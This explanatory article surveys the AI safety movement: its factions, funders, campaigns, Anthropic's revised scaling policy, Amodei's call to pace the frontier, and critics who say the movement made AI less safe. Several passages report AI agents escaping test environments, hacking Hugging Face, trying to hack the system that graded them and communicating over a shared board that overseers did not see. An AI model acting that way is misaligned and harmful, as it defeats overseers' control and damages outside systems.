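# The AI safety movement's influence on regulation, and the claims that it slowed AI or made it less safe

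## The movement, its public campaigns, and four claims about its effects

The AI safety movement consists of people and organisations that campaign or do research to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms range from engineered pandemics to the loss of human control over AI systems, and lately many members also worry about mass unemployment and the power of a few companies. The movement has no single leadership or programme. Some members want governments to ban the most powerful systems, while others help to build them because they believe careful people should be leading their development. Since 2023 its campaigners have pressed for laws in US state capitals, Washington and Brussels. Critics accuse the movement of capturing lawmaking, slowing a useful technology, making AI less safe, and helping to start the race it warns against.

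### Who belongs to the movement

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a debate among many competing voices that don't divide cleanly into two sides. The AI safety movement is nearly as mixed. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, two older networks shaped it. One grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, an online forum on rational thinking whose members took human-level AI seriously well before the mainstream did. The other is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers where they do the most good. Effective altruists began with extreme poverty, and a typical early project was to find the charity that saved the most lives per dollar. By 2019 their leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat to human survival. The two networks overlap but also quarrel, sometimes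 bitterly.

The organisations do different kinds of work. Redwood Research is a research charity. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was also one for most of its history, though its leaders have lately turned to persuading the public. The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy. The Future of Life Institute runs open letters and publishes policy proposals. Encode, which began as the youth group Encode Justice, lobbies on both present and future harms. PauseAI is an activist group that wants to halt AI development. The organisations disagree about tone as much as policy. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former video producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted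 the language, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it has supported AI safety since 2015 and that its founding donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given over $4 billion across all causes. Justen, whose employer is a grantee, puts the AI portion at more than $530 million since 2016, or roughly an eighth of the total.

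Much of this money is linked to the companies that the movement wants governments to regulate. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, the AI developer that seven former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and his stake, worth more than $500 million, reportedly went into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to an Anthropic co-founder, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The movement may come to depend more on AI wealth. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan also noted that Redwood, which OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million Coefficient grant. Insiders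 worry about this dependence too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen to the movement's funding if AI company valuations crashed. These ties are a good reason to examine what safety groups ask of legislators, but they don't show whether those requests favour the companies.

Sympathetic staff inside the AI companies make up the rest of the movement. According to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), more than 1,000 of them endorsed "pacing" frontier development in July 2026. People in the movement disagree sharply about whether Anthropic belongs to it. Many in Open Philanthropy's circle see the company as the cautious developer that can set standards for the rest and raise the alarm, while many in Yudkowsky's see it as a hypocrite. Many of its researchers clearly belong to the movement, but the company sells models and competes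 for customers, so the politics are easier to follow if one treats it as a separate party with its own interests.

### Neighbours that outsiders confuse with it

Outsiders most often confuse the safety movement with AI ethics researchers. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separated people concerned with far-future risks from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing. The ethics camp grew out of research in the mid-2010s on racial bias in facial recognition and criminal sentencing tools. One of its leading figures is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020. Duran (2026) interviewed her in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, which was framed around whether the story of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. On that view, warnings of extinction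 are part of the marketing. The confusion is still understandable, because the footnotes to the best-known safety letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), cite a paper that Gebru co-wrote.

Opponents of data centres are a different group, often local residents worried about electricity, water and construction near schools, whereas safety advocates typically like technology. Some organisers want an alliance anyway. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres are the ones that will draw a crowd. The commentator Anton Leicht warned that a populist coalition would drop catastrophic risk, which he thinks should be the central cause. In a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic, extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, which gives some support to both views.

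The distinction matters when judging the movement's influence. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, is a leader of the populist backlash against the industry and has also met Yudkowsky to discuss superintelligence. If Sanders wins a vote on AI, the safety groups may deserve all, some or none of the credit.

### From the 2015 letter to the Coxon resignation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience with his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer group, held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter was mild. It described AI's potential as great and recommended research on how to gain the benefits and avoid the pitfalls. The first signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and all three founders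 of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. The letter thus had the support of both people who would build the technology and people who would later try to stop it. Days after the letter, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The pause letter of 22 March 2023 called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed.

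Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This time several company heads signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement did not commit its signatories to any particular action, which probably explains why the companies found it easier to support than a pause.

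In October 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute jointly called for three US policies. In February 2024, a California senator introduced SB 1047, an early attempt to impose safety duties on the developers of the largest models.

In May 2024 a Bloomberg columnist declared the movement dead. The column, which The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), cited the failure of the pause petition, a Senate working group that wanted to fund AI research and keep ahead of China, better products from AI companies, and record stock markets. The columnist proposed building the systems, offering them to users and correcting the faults along the way. But the column also called the hundreds of pending state bills the biggest obstacle to AI development, and singled out one in California. Safety groups were sponsoring California's SB 1047 at the time,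 so the claim that the movement was dead described federal politics better than California's.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outsmarts humans, until it is reliably safe and has public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and the total has since passed 134,000. Signing takes little effort, however, and only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came when activists gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

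On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The public was already uneasy because both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments into real computer systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

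Coxon's testimony is well known but narrow. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and had not seen the company compromise safety. He feared the future effects of competition: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said he had left two months before his shares vested, which removes one motive for exaggeration.

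Weeks of coverage followed. Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and within four days Amodei called for a slower pace (Cheng 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). The backlash came almost as fast. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and others accused the movement of running a paid influence campaign for left-wing causes or for the big laboratories. Johnston, who writes from the safety side, collected over 10,000 posts and traced much of the hostility to accounts linked to the industry and the White House. He chose the accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so his data cannot show how widely the public shared them.

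### Terms that recur in the legal argument

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, as GPT-4 was in March 2023. Legislators need a test that a developer can apply before release, so they usually set a training-compute threshold, and duties apply to models trained with more than that number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 and several US texts use 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under only the European duties.

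An open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall released copies, so rules that seem modest to a company selling access through its own servers can trouble one that gives its weights away. A safety framework is a developer's published document saying how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example.

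Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. Opponents of AI regulation accuse Anthropic of this, arguing that it uses talk of safety to burden start-ups and open-source developers. Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against one attempt at preemption, a moratorium that would have penalised states for regulating AI. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes one that launched with over $100 million from AI investors and executives.

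### Four claims that the debate runs together

People who argue about the movement's effects tend to switch between four claims: (1) it shaped law, (2) it slowed AI, (3) it made AI less safe, and (4) it sped AI up. Each could be true or false regardless of the others, with one partial exception.

A safety group can shape a law without slowing AI development. For example, a state might adopt the group's draft requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks when all of them already do so. The movement could also slow development without a law, if its arguments persuaded a company's staff to hold back a model for three months. Safety could suffer with no change in pace if campaigners talked developers out of releasing weights and fewer outsiders could then examine the models. Safety could also improve while progress slowed, which is what most advocates hope for.

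The claim that the movement sped AI up rests largely on events that came before any of these laws, so it could be true even if no safety group had ever influenced legislation. According to Justen, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel funded them within weeks. Bostrom's book helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, has said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

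The claims about speed are a partial exception. The movement cannot have both sped up AI and slowed it, on balance, over the same years. But it could have sped AI up first, by drawing founders and money into the field in the 2010s, and slowed it later, by restraining companies in the 2020s.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It shaped law | Drafts, amendments and testimony that trace a clause to a safety group's proposal | Unions, child-safety groups and angry voters may have pushed the same way |
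| It slowed AI | Delays that companies put down to safety rules or pressure; a break in capability trends after the rules began | Progress can speed up and still fall short of where it would have been |
| It made AI less safe | Fewer open-weight releases, fewer competitors, less outside scrutiny or more serious incidents, with a causal link to safety campaigns | The two sides mean different things by "safe", and catastrophes are too rare to count |
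| It sped AI up | Founders' and investors' records showing that safety worries led them to start or fund a laboratory | Commercial rivals might have built the same systems soon afterwards |

Every row depends on what would have happened without the movement. The pause letter is a simple case. The laboratories did not stop in 2023, but to know whether the letter slowed them at all, one would need to know how fast they would have trained their next models without it, and whether executives who ignored the request still became more cautious because of the attention it drew.

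## The case made by safety advocates

Safety advocates want governments to regulate frontier AI because they doubt that companies can restrain themselves while they compete. Their argument has four steps:

1. Competition pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety.
2. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes expensive.
3. Nobody could put right some of the harms that advanced AI might cause.
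4. Governments should therefore turn some safety duties into law, so that every competitor has to meet them.

### Why advocates distrust voluntary restraint

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, feared an arms race when he worked at OpenAI in 2017. He worried that companies would rush to build the technology first and neglect safety. Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. This is one side's recollection of a long dispute within the company, but some of the AI companies' critics accept the general point about competition. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) called a few unencumbered companies racing for customers and investors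 "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might be better off if all of them slowed down, but each expects to lose if it slows down alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects this. He argues that companies already have an incentive to train models safely and face "significant liability" if they cause harm, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia says that market forces make new laws unnecessary (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Liability does give companies an incentive to avoid ordinary harms, but because it makes them pay afterwards, it deters least where the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

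Advocates' main example of a withdrawn promise comes from Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of model capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of the policy without that commitment.

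Anthropic's reasons for narrowing its safety pledge were consistent with the advocates' case. The company argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

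Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. But the company's list of versions shows that it revised the policy three more times by 26 May, and no outsider had to approve the changes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to laboratories' safety commitments.

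After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they honour their promises to stop. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which the company had dropped months earlier, in February. OpenAI's record was somewhat better. Mowshowitz notes that it had rated its Astra model "critical" under its own policy and locked it down, although Sam Altman still intended to release it soon.

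The third step concerns harms that leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Extinction is the clearest example, and the Center for AI Safety made it the subject of its one-sentence statement in 2023. Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a bridge collapses, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers revise their standards. Advocates argue that this method fails if the first serious accident could be irreversible, and that governments must therefore act before the danger is proven.

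### Light laws or a slower frontier

Critics object that such laws would slow a useful technology. Advocates have two replies, which don't fit together well.

Safety advocates argue that the laws they support are light and do not slow AI. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", which would require every frontier company to disclose its safety practices (SiliconANGLE 2026). Laws of this kind are mostly based on what companies already do. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

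Some advocates also reply that slowing the frontier would be good, because researchers need time to learn how to control the systems they are building. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said they could use that time to build better tools for seeing inside models, give outside auditors practice, strengthen control mechanisms and prepare for engineered pandemics. Thomas also put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, but called the number very approximate.

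If the laws don't slow AI development, they can't provide extra time to make AI safe. If safety depends on that time, such laws leave the main problem unsolved. An advocate who tells legislators that the laws won't slow AI, but tells supporters that they will provide extra time, would be misleading one of the two groups.

One way to reconcile them is to treat the laws as a sequence, with disclosure first and limits later. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates risk evaluation from "capability restraint". On that distinction, transparency laws mainly help with evaluation, and governments would need its results to decide when restraint was justified. Amodei made a similar argument in June, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). He said responsible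 companies had kept their requests modest while policymakers could not yet see the danger, but the evidence had become "undeniable" and that phase was over. Treating the laws as a sequence makes the position coherent, but it also confirms opponents' suspicion that some supporters of the light laws would later seek stricter ones.

The second way is to specify what AI would be slower than. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July 2026 statement on "pacing" by AI company staff and others, says the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Daniel Eth, another safety advocate, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. Both have in mind a future in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Critics who compare pacing with today's speed may therefore see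 it as a slowdown from that speed, while its supporters see it as a limit well above it. Pacing would still hold progress below what is possible. Altman, who supports it, said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that safety measures have significant costs.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The best-known argument for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei says that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wants them to take enough time to make each system safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does not propose stopping training or technical progress.

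Amodei gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He believes this has drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

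His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give an outside team lasting access like that of an employee, so that the team could check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Hammond, for example, thinks companies would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law.
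- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed a form of joint slowdown, a five-step scheme in which developers would respond together when tests found dangerous capabilities. Amodei is one of the most prominent supporters of a slowdown, but he thinks the movement's most famous demand, the 2023 call for a pause, "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

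Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay the day it appeared, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. OpenAI also agreed to admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the evaluators, and added that a handful of companies should not control the process. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown.

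These endorsements required little sacrifice from the people who made them. The only part that Anthropic adopted alone gives outsiders access but does not limit the company's speed, so the essay did not restore the promise the company had dropped in February. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to regulate, and asked why the industry should police itself. Some critics go further and see a plan to shut out cheaper rivals. Alexander rejects that charge, partly because Amodei held the same fears before he had a company to protect.

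### Transparency, a halt, or a fight with Anthropic

People in the movement disagree about whether Amodei's plan moves too slowly or comes from the wrong person. Supporters of transparency laws want disclosure and incident reports now, with stronger duties if the evidence justifies them. Supporters of pacing want governments and companies to prepare ways to slow down. Mowshowitz, for instance, likes the idea of requiring a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before a developer goes further. He also likes the idea of a rule reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety work.

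Others want a halt. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, argues that nobody at a frontier laboratory can now rationally work on improving capabilities. He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is great enough, he says, a company should stop for its own sake, and its example makes it easier for others to stop. Anthropic reasoned the opposite in February. Both sides are guessing how competitors would react, since no leading laboratory has tried stopping. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving but said he had become much less confident after the summer's incidents.

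The argument became public in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a statement it had led that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories include leaders of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI and the campaign group ControlAI, and numbered more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

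More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe, and remained true to that vision.

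The statement shows how bitter the split has become, but it gives little indication of what should replace Anthropic's approach. It contains no policy, so people who want a halt could sign it alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Its complaint about lobbying can also cover opposite grievances. The Center for AI Safety's own announcement accused Anthropic of trying to weaken safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*, whereas opponents of regulation usually accuse the company of wanting too much of it. Advocates had also argued over Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so many state rules.

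### Which steps rest on evidence

The second step has the best support, because the public record clearly shows that Anthropic made a promise, found it burdensome and then withdrew it. Legislators can also repeal or weaken a law, but unlike a company revising its own policy, they have to do so openly and against opposition.

The evidence that competition leads companies to cut corners is good but less direct. Anthropic named competition as a reason for dropping the pledge, though even Coxon had not seen the company cut corners. The Hugging Face attack exposed poor supervision at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI discovered only after the attack that its models had been able to use a shared message board during months of training. But carelessness, inexperience or bad luck could cause the same failure at a company with no rivals.

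The third step combines a near-truism, that nobody could reverse an extinction, with a forecast of how likely one is, which is a matter of judgement. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is strong evidence that the fear extends well beyond the companies, but much weaker evidence that the number is right, since there are no past cases to learn from. Amodei's forecast is easier to test because its deadline falls between March and September 2027. Even then, the absence of a disaster would not refute it, because he wrote about what such a swarm could do, and companies may have improved their defences in the meantime.

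If one accepts the other steps, it follows reasonably well that some duties must be law, but the argument doesn't establish which ones. The advocates' best example is Anthropic's policy change, yet their mildest proposal, requiring companies to publish their policies, would not have stopped it, because Anthropic published the new policy and explained the change. To hold a company to a promise to pause, a government would need to set the conditions itself or forbid the company to loosen them. Such a law could slow development. It would also need to cover the competitors that matter, and Hammond concedes that an agreement among American companies leaves the problem of China unsolved.

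Advocates can't claim credit for a safer outcome just because no catastrophe has happened. Suppose a law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A year without one would be 99% likely with the law and 98% likely without it, so it would be almost no evidence that the law worked. Even ten such years in a row would be about 90% likely with the law and 82% likely without it.

Safety advocates would have to show that a safety group's work changed a legal duty and that the duty changed what a company did, for example by making it fix, before release, a fault it would otherwise have missed. Those who defend a slowdown must also show that researchers used the extra months to make systems safer. Embedded evaluators could supply some of this evidence if they are free to publish what they find, including cases where a company ignored them.

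## The argument that safety advocacy makes AI less safe

Some critics think safety advocates are making AI more dangerous. Matthew Petti argued this in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Other writers had already developed parts of the argument in more detail, and some of them take the dangers of advanced AI very seriously.

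### Petti's argument

Petti begins with the oddity that the most dramatic warnings about AI come from people who build it. For example, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade at 10%. Petti argues that this happens because many frontier researchers and many of the people who warn about their work share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity.

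He thinks this belief does harm in three ways. Would-be regulators, including the leaders of AI companies, are trying to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". A ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. The belief also leads to "bizarre design choices" that make AI harder to control.

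The claim about research matters most for safety, and it could be true regardless of what anyone believes about superintelligence. If a licensing law kept a hospital from using a model to find flaws in its software, the hospital would be less safe, even if the legislators had never heard of superintelligence. The claim about shared beliefs might explain why people support such a law, but it can't show that the law does harm.

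Petti also questions the forecasts behind the fear. He asks whether AI could outdo people at all kinds of tasks or will always be good at some and bad at others, and whether recursive self-improvement would set off an uncontrollable "intelligence explosion". He also asks whether something smarter than humans would stay fixated on arbitrary, destructive goals, and whether greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human will and the workings of an economy. These are serious objections because the extinction scenarios depend on the answers, but they are weaker against the nearer dangers that advocates also cite. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face only needed to be good at hacking.

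### Whether the companies and their critics believe the same things

For the claim about shared beliefs, Petti relies on the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL while working with Timnit Gebru. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements. Ozy Brennan, a critic of the term, defines them roughly as follows in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
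| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human beings, for example with indefinitely long lives or new senses |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become new kinds of "posthuman" mind |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | Yudkowsky's community, which tries to improve how people reason and decide |
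| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym? Read This*, Torres argues that nobody can fully explain the race to build superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies in the acronym. Personal links do exist. For instance, Yudkowsky took part in the extropian movement before he founded rationalism, and Torres says Yudkowsky's writing helped inspire Amodei to work on AI.

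Torres describes the quarrel between "doomers" and "accelerationists" as a "narcissism of small differences", in which people who agree on nearly everything fight over the rest. Torres's main examples are Yudkowsky for the doomers and Guillaume Verdon for the accelerationists. By Torres's account, both men hope that posthuman minds will spread through the universe, and the one significant difference is that Yudkowsky would stop the research until people know how to give a superintelligence human values. Regulators can't treat the two camps as one faction, because this difference is most of the dispute about regulation, even if it is a small part of a theory about the fate of the universe.

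Brennan makes a related objection. Brennan thinks TESCREAL is useful for explaining the background to Silicon Valley's debates but misleading as a description of what each person believes. By Brennan's analogy, Republicans and Democrats share many assumptions about voting and free speech, which a medieval peasant would need to learn to follow their arguments, but the two parties don't want the same laws. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres partly agrees, and counts as TESCREALists only those who want to create posthuman species. Worry about AI extends beyond that group. In the 2024 survey Alexander cites, 72% of researchers who present papers at AI conferences said that AI safety research should have a higher priority, and it is unlikely that all of them want posthuman successors.

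Even people who share the belief in superintelligence act on it differently. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also blames the pursuit of superintelligence for present harms, but he holds laboratories and their "reckless experiments" responsible. If a company builds something dangerous because it believes in superintelligence, the people who asked it to stop are not to blame merely for sharing the belief. Petti blames the safety movement in his title, so he needs to show that the movement's advice caused harm.

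### Arguments and guilt by association

Much of what makes articles like Petti's persuasive is their wording. Before giving any evidence, he puts "AI safety" in quotation marks, which implies that the movement's name is false. The quotation marks aren't an argument, but they do little harm if the rest of the article supports that claim.

Petti's treatment of effective altruism is worse. He notes that it influenced Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, then adds in brackets that it also influenced Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who committed an enormous fraud. This is guilt by association, since the fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous or whether licensing would help. Brennan points out that effective altruists condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do evil things.

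Bankman-Fried is more relevant as a donor. *The Past and Future of AI Safety* quotes an earlier *Reason* article by the same author, which described the movement as "heavily backed by billionaires" such as Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. Their money may help explain how the movement gained influence, but it doesn't show that the movement's advice is wrong.

Other critics on the right use the same method. The day before Petti's article appeared, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to what it calls the censorship industry. It criticises METR, which evaluates AI models, partly because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and partly because METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government. The government money could bear on METR's independence, but the chief executive's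 view on immigration isn't evidence of how well METR tests models.

The acronym TESCREAL combines an insult with an argument based on a history of ideas that anyone can check. Torres concedes that people who call it a term of abuse aren't entirely wrong, because Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they saw as dangerous and "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.)". A reader who first sees the word in *Reason* may adopt that judgement without seeing the case for it. Torres is also an awkward ally for a libertarian. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That would go much further than most of what safety advocates request.

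Calling a belief "almost religious" isn't an argument against it either, unless the critic can show that believers ignore evidence. Some people within the debate think a few do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

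Petti mistakes a forecast for a wish when he calls *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known people in AI safety, perhaps the clearest effective altruist vision. In the nightmare version, a machine replaces humanity with bioengineered pets. In the version he calls "utopian" (his quotation marks), the US government forces the laboratories to consolidate under presidential control, pressures China into putting advanced computers under international control, and finally creates a world government run by a benevolent AI. Petti finds this dystopian, as many readers will. But an epidemiologist can predict that an outbreak will end only after soldiers seal off a city without recommending that they do so. To treat the scenario as a programme, a critic would have to show that its authors want governments to follow it.

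Petti's complaint still raises a fair question. If people who accept these assumptions struggle to imagine a good outcome without an extreme concentration of power, advocates who share the assumptions should explain how they would avoid one.

### Openness as a safety measure

The claim that restrictions deprive the public of knowledge and defences has better advocates than Petti. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued for it in detail three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying mainly to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed standards for developing the most capable models and discussed enforcing them through licences.

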